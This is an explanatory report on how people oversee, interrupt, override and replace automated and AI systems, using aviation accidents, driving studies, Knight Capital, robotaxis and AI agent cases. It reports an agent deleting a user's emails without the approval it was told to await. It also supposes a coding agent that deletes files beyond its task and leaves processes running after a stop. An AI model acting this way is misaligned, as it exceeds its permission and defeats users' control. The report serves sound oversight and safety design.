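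Users mostly interrupted the agent for reasons other than stopping something dangerous. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others the user had enough help already or wanted to take over the next step. The figures come from one company's product, used mostly for programming, where people can test the results.

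An interruption rate is not enough to tell how many faults people missed. If 2% of turns contain a serious fault, users who interrupt 9% of turns might catch all of those faults or none. To count the missed faults, someone has to know which turns were faulty.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests, and most of these are probably harmless, so a dangerous one looks much like the rest. It is a subtle sign of trouble in the middle of a task that has gone well so far, and people usually carry on, much as pilots do with an unstable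 approach.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a developer whose files were at risk. Those who saw the command late in a session may also have been the ones who clicked through requests fastest. And Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even so, a company can easily repeat the test on its own systems by occasionally slipping a harmless imitation of a dangerous request into its staff's work and measuring how often they fail to stop it.

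## Displays and decision aids for the person who decides

People in a hurry usually decide from what a screen shows them. The screen can show the state of the system, such as "Engine failure" (a status display), or the action to take, such as "Abort" (a command display). With a status display, the operator still has to work out what to do, which takes time. A command display saves that time, but a wrong command can lead the operator to take the wrong action.

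### "Engine failure" or "Abort"

When an engine fails during takeoff, the screens in a computerised cockpit show "Engine failure". Inagaki points out that pilots must then interpret the message, which means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, and that they sometimes get this wrong.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" when an engine failed but left the decision to the person. It worked better than the usual "Engine failure" caution, which leaves the person to work out which action the failure calls for.

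Such advice expires within seconds. An aircraft that is 5 knots below V1 and gaining 5 knots a second reaches V1 one second later, so the correct advice may change from "Abort" to "Go" while the pilot is still reading. The pilot may then suspect that the computer was wrong the first time, although it was right both times. Inagaki and colleagues argue that this "time-fragility" may affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in their own judgement. A pilot who has lost trust will probably hesitate longer at the next alert, so more of the advice will expire unused. Inagaki and colleagues therefore designed and tested a display that makes the expiry visible.

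Even so, a better display did not make decisions as accurate as handing authority to the computer did, probably because an "Abort" message shortens only the time the pilot spends on interpretation. The pilot still has to notice the message, believe it and move the throttles.

A command also covers only the action it names. In December 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, tried to climb as soon as they got a terrain alert. They had extended the speed brakes during the descent and forgot to retract them, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki suggests that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. An engineer who obeys a "Pause agent" message can similarly overlook jobs the agent has already scheduled on other servers, so the screen should list whatever will keep running after the pause.

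### When the command is wrong

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment with a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display's information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The harm from inaccurate information was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

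The study concludes that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That seems too strict, because the better choice depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much time people have. Suppose operators choose correctly 90% of the time when a status display is right and 60% when it is wrong. With a command display, they choose correctly 95% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. The command display then gives better results if the aid is right more than 80% of the time. If operators are so rushed that they choose correctly only 75% of the time with an accurate status display, and the other rates stay the same, the command display is better once the aid is right more than half the time. These figures are invented, but a company can measure the real rates for its own operators.

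Commands have another advantage when two people must act together, because they can be coordinated. A collision-avoidance system can advise one crew to descend and the other to climb, but a map of nearby aircraft does not show either crew what the other is about to do. On July 1, 2002, two airliners converging over southern Germany received such advice. The crew advised to descend did so, but the other crew also descended, because an air traffic controller had told them to. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, uses the accident to show how dangerous it is to do the opposite of coordinated advice.

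### Takeoff monitors and countdowns

Some takeoff monitors show both the aircraft's state and the recommended action. NASA's version, described in *Simulator evaluation of a display for a Takeoff Performance Monitoring System*, shows the runway and marks the aircraft's position, the point where it should reach V1 and the point where it would come to rest if the pilot rejected the takeoff now. A flag shows whether the system recommends continuing or rejecting the takeoff. Thirty-two experienced pilots tried the display in a Boeing 737 simulator and rated it satisfactory to good, but these ratings don't show whether it improved their decisions.

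There is some evidence that such monitors improve decisions too. Learmount, an aviation journalist, reported "dramatic improvements" in go/no-go decisions in simulator tests at the Dutch laboratory NLR. According to FlightGlobal, in NLR's procedure the pilot who was not flying watched the monitor and called out "stop" or "go". Bove and Andersen (2002), in *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision during take-off*, tested another prototype in a full-flight simulator and called the results promising.

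Cranfield University produced a more modest design. It adds a bar beside the airspeed that shows whether the aircraft is accelerating as fast as it should, and the bar disappears at V1. Learmount describes it as "informative, not executive". None of these monitors became standard equipment. One likely worry is that a false "reject" just before V1 could cause the overrun that the monitor is meant to prevent.

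NASA's predicted stopping point works like a countdown measured in runway distance. The operator of an AI system could have a similar countdown measured in minutes. Suppose an agent moving a database will delete the old copy at 15:00, and an engineer needs two minutes to pause it safely. The countdown should end at 14:58, because a decision made at 14:59 would come too late. Pilots use V1 in the same way, since it allows for their reaction time.

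The experiments tested whole displays, so the effect of a countdown alone is unknown. A countdown might do harm by encouraging people to wait until the end. It also looks precise even when the deadline is a guess. If engineers know only that the deletion will happen between 14:30 and 15:00, the screen should count down to 14:30.

### Fewer alarms, and graded ones

Suppressing minor warnings, as many aircraft do at high speed during takeoff, may also help in a control room. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant in Turin. Four groups of participants had increasing levels of support, and everyone had three faults to handle.

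In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague would have needed to repair the fault. People whose system filtered out non-critical alarms failed less often than those who saw every alarm (p = 0.034), although they set the cooling less precisely. Filtering made little difference with the two easier faults, which caused few alarms. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would look significant by chance, but filtering helped most in the scenario with the most alarms, as one would expect.

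Suppressing alerts can also hide a serious problem, as it did when the stall warning on Air France 447 stopped during the stall. A company that mutes alerts while an agent performs a delicate step should therefore never mute alerts about lost data, and should show the muted ones as soon as the step ends.

A designer can grade weak alarms instead of hiding them. Terrain warning systems in airliners grade alarms by the time left before a possible collision. According to Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, a caution comes roughly 40 to 60 seconds before and a warning 20 to 30 seconds before. The caution gives the crew time to check, and the warning means they should climb.

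A likelihood alarm indicates how probable a fault is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested one that used colours or spoken phrases on people who had to follow a moving target while checking a set of numbers for signs of a fault. The alarm helped them divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their load. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) later had 30 pilots fly a simulator with an aid for handling icing. Pilots who saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability.

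A graded alarm suits the drone from the worked example. After one alarm, the fault is 27% likely, so the screen could show "Possible fault, take another reading". After two independent alarms, it is 87% likely, and the screen could show "Probable fault, return home". The grades help only if these probabilities are about right, so the probabilities should not come from an AI system's own estimates, which are often overconfident.

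### Short checklists

A checklist is the simplest decision aid, and the evidence for it is good. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, with and without crisis checklists. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

The length of a checklist matters a great deal when time is short. When geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 in January 2009, the crew had about three and a half minutes before they landed on the Hudson River. Their checklist for losing both engines assumed a failure at high altitude, where they would have had far more time, and they did not reach the part about landing on water. A checklist should therefore begin with the step that must be done soonest, which for a coding agent is usually withdrawing its permission to delete.

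Moving a checklist from paper to a screen seems to matter less. In the Turin experiment, people with on-screen procedures responded faster to the easiest fault (p = 0.029), but the consequences for the plant were not significantly different in any of the three scenarios. When time is very short, hearing information is faster than reading it. Pilots call out "V1" so that the colleague who is flying does not have to look for it.

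### Designs for automation that needs help

Most of these aids report a fault to someone already watching, but a highly automated system may have to bring in a person busy with other work. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, proposes a design in which the automation consults the person before it reaches its limit, instead of handing everything over when it gets there.

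Their example is a future air traffic control system in which the automation steers the aircraft and a human controller makes the longer-term plans. Two aircraft are on course to pass less than the required 5 nautical miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them right, but that would take it too close to the neighbouring sector, and the automation has no authority to ask the controller there for permission. A left turn would avoid the border but make the flight longer.

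The design has four steps. The automation detects that it needs help, then determines whether, when and how to query the controller. The controller considers the question and responds, and the automation carries out the answer. The question should match the level at which the controller works, so it covers permission to fly near the border and omits the details of steering. Designers fix this level in advance to make the system predictable, but the timing of the question depends on how busy the controller is. The controller must answer before it is too late for the turn to work.

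Having the automation ask the person one question is attractive because answering it is much easier than taking over an unfamiliar situation. Nylin and colleagues developed the idea with a scripted simulation of automation that does not yet exist, so it remains a proposal. It also works only if the automation detects its own limit, so an agent that mistakenly treats deleting a file as permitted will not ask.

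CODA, a European prototype assistant for air traffic controllers, deals with the related problem of who holds which task. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, give it three modes:

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Carries out the task |
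| Proactive-Light | Recommends an action | Confirms it before CODA acts |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts the task and gives notice | Can veto it |

CODA chooses the mode based on the traffic, the number of tasks and the controller's readiness, which it may estimate from signals such as brain activity and heart rate. It also forecasts a short time ahead so it can offer help before the busiest moment. The screen always shows who is handling each task. The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart and resolving conflicts in every mode.

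Veyrié and colleagues worked out the limits in workshops with expert controllers, including when the mode may change and how much explanation to show. They did not measure whether controllers perform better with the design. Changing modes too often could be a problem. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task passed between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

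A company could apply CODA's ownership rule to a coding agent without using CODA's brain sensors. The screen might list tests and formatting under the agent's name and list deployment and deletion under an engineer's. When a fault appears, the engineer can see at once which tasks to take back.

### Tests of AI advisers

One of the four Turin groups also had an AI adviser that recommended specific settings to the operator. The adviser combined a model of the plant built from expert knowledge with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used data from 47 participants to compare those who had the adviser with those who did not, and found that it improved performance and reduced workload.

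The effect on people's awareness of the plant's state is less clear. Abbas and colleagues report an increase in their abstract, but in their introduction they warn of a possible decrease and of over-reliance. This matters because someone who follows advice without understanding the plant will do well only while the advice is good. The researchers could also predict from the logs, with 95.8% accuracy, whether a participant would handle the fault successfully. A system could use such predictions to call for a second person, but it would first have to be shown to work with experienced operators.

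*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), an older study, tested whether an aid should recommend anything at all. In it, 32 professional pilots chose where to land when they could not reach their destination. Some pilots had an aid that recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Others had "continuous support", which made no recommendations but highlighted problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third version combined the two, and a fourth had no AI. The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers tuned by hand, so the aid was much simpler than a current language model.

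After an engine failure, six of the eight pilots with continuous support came up with their own options instead of taking the first airports on the list, compared with only two of the eight with recommendations. Pilots with the combined version decided faster, probably because they already knew the situation when the recommendation appeared.

In another scenario, Hamburg airport had closed and the aid made a plausible recommendation to divert to Hanover. The aid ignored traffic, and many other aircraft would be heading there too. This time all eight pilots in each of the three AI groups also generated their own options. Experienced people can evidently consider alternatives to a recommendation, at least when researchers have told them what the aid leaves out and asked them to think aloud. With eight pilots per group, the differences between versions of the aid are only suggestive.

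Zhang and colleagues make a good case for giving support before anything goes wrong. An AI company could display, even on ordinary days, whether the older version is ready to take over and how long a rollback would take. An engineer who glances at this display every morning will need less explanation when a fault appears.

### When the aid shares the fault

All these designs become dangerous if the aid depends on the part that has failed. On Air France 447, the guidance display was a command display, and at times it indicated a climb. It relied on the same flight data as the systems that had just disconnected, and the pilots would have been better off if it had been blank.

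An aid can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985 one engine of a Boeing 747 failed at 41,000 feet near San Francisco, and the autopilot held the aircraft steady by lowering the left wing. The crew concentrated on the falling airspeed and did not notice how much the autopilot was correcting. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and dived about 32,000 feet before he recovered. Automatic retries of failed requests can hide a fault in an AI service in a similar way. Engineers still see a low error rate while the model fails more often, so the screen should also show the number of retries.

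A decision aid's overall accuracy is a misleading guide to how well it detects serious faults. Suppose an aid checks an AI system for 1,000 hours, and a serious fault is present in 20 of them. The aid is right in all 980 normal hours, but because it relies on the system's own reports, it detects the fault in only 5 of the 20 faulty hours. Its overall accuracy is 98.5%, yet it misses three-quarters of the hours with a serious fault.

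The screen should show where the data behind each piece of advice came from. When those data are in doubt, it should withdraw the advice and display a message such as "No advice: log unavailable".

### Testing an aid that is sometimes wrong

A company that tests an aid only when it works will learn little about its main risk. It should compare three groups of operators, one with no aid, one with a status display and one with a command display, under realistic time limits. The trials should include several kinds of failure:

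| What the aid does | What the trial measures |
|---|---|
| Gives correct advice | Whether the aid helps at all |
| Recommends continuing despite a serious fault | Missed stops |
| Recommends stopping for a harmless fault | Needless stops |
| Stays silent during a serious fault | Whether people still watch the system |
| Shows advice that has expired | Whether people notice the time |
| Fails for the same reason as the system | Whether people check another source |

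In a test, the first failure should come without warning, after a run of correct advice. In a driving experiment that Inagaki describes, 20 students had to brake when the car ahead slowed too sharply for their cruise control. They received correct alerts in seven trials in a row, but no alert came in the eighth, and they braked significantly late. A test that began with a failure would have missed this effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments like this, in which people use the same algorithm many times.

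Each person can experience a first failure only once, so the test needs a fair number of people. If 20% of one group and 50% of another would follow the wrong advice, the company needs about 39 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small team can borrow staff who do similar work in other departments.

Wrong advice will be much more common in the test than in use, so the company should weight the results by how often the aid is wrong about real faults. Suppose operators miss 12% of necessary stops without the aid, 4% when the aid is right and 60% when it is wrong. The aid then reduces missed stops only if it is wrong about fewer than one in seven serious faults. A company without evidence that its aid is that reliable should show operators the state of the system but not the aid's advice.

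## Carrying out the stop or handover

An operator who decides to stop a system still has to make it stop and get its work done some other way. Either task can fail even when the decision was good. Deciding also uses up some of the available time, which leaves less for both tasks.

### Five steps

Suppose a coding agent has started deleting files outside its task. The engineer on call has five things to do, in an order that suits most faults:

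1. Limit the harm. Withdrawing the agent's permission to delete takes seconds, and everything else can wait until that is done.
2. Start the fallback. An older version or a person takes over the urgent work. If the agent can do no more damage, the engineer should start the fallback before switching the agent off, so that no work gets lost in between.
3. Confirm that the system has stopped. The engineer checks the disk and the server logs for new changes, because the agent may have launched other programs that keep running without it.
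4. Tell those affected. Users need to know when the fault began and what to do about it, such as restoring a backup.
5. Preserve the records. These include the logs, the prompts, the settings and the exact model version.

Some records disappear when a server restarts. A company should therefore run a program that copies them continuously, so that nobody has to choose between saving evidence and stopping the damage.

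### What an override must offer

An override lets an operator replace or cancel what the system is doing. It should take one action, work in any system state, and visibly confirm that it worked.

Standards for factory machinery have long covered most of the questions about how to stop a system. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to be available at all times and to take priority over every other function. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. IEC 60204-1 allows an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to bring the machine to a controlled halt first. A controlled halt is better for an AI agent that is halfway through moving a database.

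An engineer who has to log in, find the right server and type a command from memory can make a mistake at each step. A single button avoids these mistakes, but people will also press it by accident or too readily. The button should therefore only pause the system, because a pause is easy to undo.

The override must not depend on the faulty system's cooperation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without her approval. She wrote afterwards that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. A separate program that cancels an agent's passwords and access keys works even if the agent doesn't read or obey a message telling it to stop.

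Whoever overrides the system should check that the override took effect, since the system may never carry out the command. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the controls signalled a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, and the operators took more than two hours to realise it. For the coding agent, "Stop command sent" likewise shows only that the command was sent. "No file changes for 60 seconds" is better evidence, provided the figure comes from the disk.

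### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crews crashed because of a fault, even though the plane had a working override meant to stop it. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight.

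Pilots could stop or reverse the tail movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. To keep MCAS from restarting, they could use two cutout switches on the control stand. These also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the tail, so they had to move it by turning a wheel by hand.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, describes how three crews responded.

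| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, October 28, 2018 | Used the cutout switches, turned them back, saw the problem return and used them again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements with the wheel switches, the last few only partly | Crashed; 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Used the cutout switches after the second movement, then apparently turned them back about half a minute before impact | Crashed; 157 people died |

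Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within one second and react within three more. The first crew in the table took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise it and halt MCAS, according to ThePrint. That is 55 times as long as Boeing assumed, even with a third pilot in the cockpit who may have helped.

The assumption failed partly because Boeing had tested the fault without the alerts that would accompany it. In the simulator, engineers moved the tail as MCAS would have done, and the pilots felt the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor. On all three flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts would affect pilots' responses.

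Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slow to react even without the extra alerts. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which one Boeing pilot reacted in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". Six internal Boeing documents repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, but this part relies on Boeing's own documents. The committee also cites an international review that found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times.

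The Ethiopian crew had an advantage over the Lion Air crews because the FAA had since ordered a change to the flight manual that described the fault and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off. They found the switches quickly, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and neither way of correcting it worked well anymore. Ethiopia's preliminary report records the first officer saying the manual wheel was not working. The crew probably turned the switches back on to regain electric control, and MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they used that control.

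An override should therefore leave people with the controls they need to recover. A company would repeat the mistake if switching off a coding agent also cut the engineers' only connection to the servers it had been changing.

The crews' performance also mattered. Indonesia's investigators, whose findings the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, criticised how the pilots of Lion Air 610 flew manually, used checklists and communicated. They also found that the previous crew had not logged the shaking control column or the checklist that led them to the cutout switches, and that neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next morning's pilots knew about either. Preserving records is the last step in the procedure, but in this case a two-line entry might have led the next crew to the cutout switches.

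### How long drivers need to take over

Driving researchers have measured handovers more often than anyone else. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments in which people took over from a car that was driving itself. Take-over time was measured from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

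Some of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which allows a firmer estimate of what slows drivers down.

| Comparison | Change in average time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, against not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Long time budget, against a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second faster |
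| An alert, against none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Alert by sound, against a visual alert only | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds on average to take over, presumably because they had no reason to hurry, so the effect of a long time budget is less worrying than it looks. Practice is a bigger concern, because most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, while a driver on a real road may be taking over for the first time.

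These averages are a poor basis for a safety limit. Collisions depend on the slowest drivers, and the published averages usually leave out people who did not react at all. Similarly, Sherry and Bashatah could not use 13 of the 48 crashes they studied, including some in which the driver never intervened. Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies. Alerts were associated with a 65% shorter takeover time, and displays projected onto the windscreen with a 15% shorter one. The figure for alerts is far larger than the half-second that Zhang and colleagues found, but it comes from a regression across studies that may have differed in other ways, so the half-second is probably the safer estimate. Heavier traffic was also associated with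 faster takeovers in the 51 studies, whereas it slowed drivers by about half a second in Zhang and colleagues' direct comparisons.

A fault that gives no warning is even harder to handle, because the driver must first notice it. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole and colleagues made a simulated car's automatic steering fail without an alert. Drivers responded later when the failure was mild, and even later when they were also doing a mental task. A mild failure leaves more time, but the model the researchers fitted to the results still predicted frequent unsafe outcomes. Operators of AI services face the same difficulty when a model gets slightly worse without setting off an alarm.

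### Hands on the wheel

Drivers can take the controls long before they understand the road situation. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily, more than ten times the average takeover time. Drivers with very little time may respond quickly but brake or swerve too hard. One earlier review concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Both figures look optimistic if the driver has to do more than avoid one obstacle.

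Companies that run online services often record how soon an engineer acknowledges an alert, which shows only that the engineer has responded. A more useful measure is how soon the engineer can correctly state what is still running, what has stopped and what the system was about to do next. An engineer who acknowledges an alert in one minute and needs another twenty to work out those answers has taken twenty-one minutes to take over.

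### When the stop itself does harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side collision, so the car started to pull over, as it usually would after one, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

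Pulling over is a reasonable default, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But to pull over safely, the car must correctly detect what is around and beneath it, and it may fail to do so just after a collision. After any contact with a pedestrian, it is safer for the car to stay put until a person has checked. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November and changed how they respond after a crash.

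Cruise also failed to give the authorities a full account of the collision. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the collision, partly because officials believed it had withheld information. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Staff at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, made a fault worse by undoing a change. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what happened on August 1, 2012. Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician had missed one of the eight. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched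 it on. When orders with that signal arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending out new orders because the old function could no longer tell when an order had been filled. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function on those too.

Knight had no procedure for halting the servers. Its engineers searched for the cause while trading continued, and in one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers also still had the old function, so incoming orders now activated it on all eight. In about 45 minutes, the servers turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

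Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first attempt, and the engineers had good reason to suspect the new code, but they were wrong to experiment on a system that was still trading. If they had disconnected the servers first, customers would have lost a service for a while, but a wrong guess about the cause would have done little harm. Knight also missed an earlier chance to catch the problem, when 97 automatic emails sent from about 8 a.m. mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

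In the San Francisco power outage of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars caused harm by waiting for answers from overloaded remote staff. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and cut power to about 130,000 customers, about 21,000 of whom still had none the next morning, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). The outage also disrupted mobile networks.

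A backlog builds quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 40 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but if 120 a minute arrive for ten minutes, 400 cars will be waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait another five minutes. A fallback that handles ordinary demand can therefore fail when every car needs it at once.

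Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. Hiring enough staff to answer them all would be expensive, and would not help if the phone network also failed. It would be better to give each car a default action that it can carry out alone if staff do not answer within, say, 20 seconds. The car could treat the junction as a four-way stop, or wait at the kerb if it has not yet reached the junction.

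### Automatic fallback before it is too late

A machine can start the fallback itself if it can predict when recovery will become impossible. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this on a simulated car whose route planner sometimes gave faulty commands, such as to skip a required stop or enter a closed area. Ordinary safety monitors can miss these faults because they check whether the car is about to crash.

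One monitor predicts the effects of each command to a car several steps ahead. If it finds that the car will become unsafe or unable to finish its trip, it rejects the command, and the car slows down and keeps to its lane. In 108 runs with each method, the car finished 44% of its trips with no monitor, 44% with a standard crash monitor and 73% with the new one.

Timing accounts for much of the improvement. A monitor that checked only the car's present state detected a fault in 41% of runs, but the car finished only 44% of its trips, often because the monitor reacted too late. Looking one or two steps ahead raised the completion rate to just over half. Looking four steps ahead raised it to 72%, and the car used the fallback only about a third as often. Looking further ahead added almost no benefit. At four steps, the monitor rejected 8% of good commands in trips without faults, though the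 researchers measured this on few trips.

All 30 trips that still failed did so after the fallback had started, 21 of them in dense traffic. Slowing down and keeping to a lane was often not enough to recover. For this simulated car, a better fallback would now help more than a better alarm. Tsai and Hariri deliberately placed the faults near points where recovery would soon become difficult, so real systems may gain less from looking ahead.

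The same idea applies to a database move. Suppose the move must finish by 06:00 and the older version would need two hours to complete it. If the agent looks healthy at 03:50 but will clearly miss the deadline, it should hand over then.

### Rolling back or patching

When a new model version has a fault, the company can patch it or roll it back. A patch changes one part, such as the system prompt or a filter, and leaves the new version running. A rollback returns everyone to the earlier version. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o in 2025. It changed the prompt within hours, and the rollback then took about a day.

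A patch is fast and keeps the new version's improvements, but it is also a new change that few people have tested, and it may hide one symptom while the fault continues elsewhere. A rollback restores familiar behaviour, including the old version's faults. If the new version closed a security hole, rolling back reopens it. Where the older version still works, it usually makes sense to patch first to limit the harm and then roll back to end the fault.

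To roll back, the company has to restore the older model along with its original prompt, tools and filters, because nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt. It also has to check that the older version can read whatever the new one has saved, such as users' stored preferences. Then it moves a small share of traffic to the older version, watches for errors and moves the rest as servers become free. Knight's rollback failed because its engineers didn't make a similar compatibility check. They removed the new code, but incoming orders still carried the signal that the old code would misread.

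### How a fallback decays

A fallback that worked last year may not work now, even if nobody has changed it, because people lose skills they don't use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

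Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well, but many struggled to keep track of their position and work out what to do next without the computer. This suggests that an engineer who relies on an agent may still write good code by hand but struggle to find out why a large system has failed.

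Staff numbers can shrink as well. Suppose 60 patients arrive at a hospital in a busy hour and a nurse needs three minutes to rank each one. Three nurses can take over from the triage model, but if the hospital has since cut the team to one, 40 patients an hour will go unranked, however skilled that nurse is.

Older software can stop working properly when the systems around it change. In 2005 Knight moved the part of its program that counted completed trades but did not retest a disused function that depended on it, and the damage appeared seven years later. An older AI model can also fail if a tool it calls has changed its format, or if the company has given the model's servers to the new version. If the model belongs to another company, that company may have withdrawn it.

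### A drill that measures the fallback

A hospital can find out whether its nurses could replace the triage model without putting patients at risk. On an ordinary shift, and without notice, a supervisor hides the model's rankings from the nurses and starts a clock. The model keeps running out of sight, and a doctor who can see its rankings ends the drill if a patient is in danger. The hospital then measures:

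- how long the nurses take to notice that the rankings have gone and start work by hand
- how long they take to rank everyone who is waiting
- how often their rankings agree with those of a senior doctor who reviews the cases later
- whether they told the wards and kept a record

Drill times matter more than pass or fail results. If the hospital considers 20 minutes the longest safe delay and the nurses exceed it in 3 of 20 drills, they are too late 15% of the time, far above the 0.1% limit that Sherry and Bashatah propose. Even 20 successes in 20 drills would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The hospital would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

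A hospital can't run 3,000 drills, but it can use the method Sherry and Bashatah suggest, which is to estimate how the time for each step varies and then simulate the whole procedure thousands of times. The estimates depend on how often people perform the step and how clear its cue is. When they had Claude turn a user manual into a list of steps, the steps lacked the most important part, the trigger that tells the operator to take over. A hospital can check its own instructions for that omission in an afternoon.

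Some drills should last a whole shift, because a team that copes for an hour may be exhausted after eight. The company can test an older model version by constantly sending it 1% of live traffic, which will quickly reveal a broken tool or an unreadable file. This will not reveal whether the older version has enough servers for everybody, so the company should occasionally move all its traffic to that version at a quiet hour and time the switch.

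## Restricting part of a service and deciding when to resume

If an operator's fallback can't handle all the work, the operator may still be able to switch off only the faulty part of the service. To do this, the operator has to know where the fault occurs, and someone must later decide when to lift the restriction.

### When a restriction is enough

Restricting an AI system can replace stopping it entirely only if the fault is tied to conditions that the operator can recognise beforehand and keep the system out of. Suppose a hospital's triage model ranks some patients too low. If the fault affects only children under five, the hospital can send all of them to a nurse, because it knows their ages. It can't do this if the fault affects patients with unusual symptoms, because nobody knows who they are until someone has examined them.

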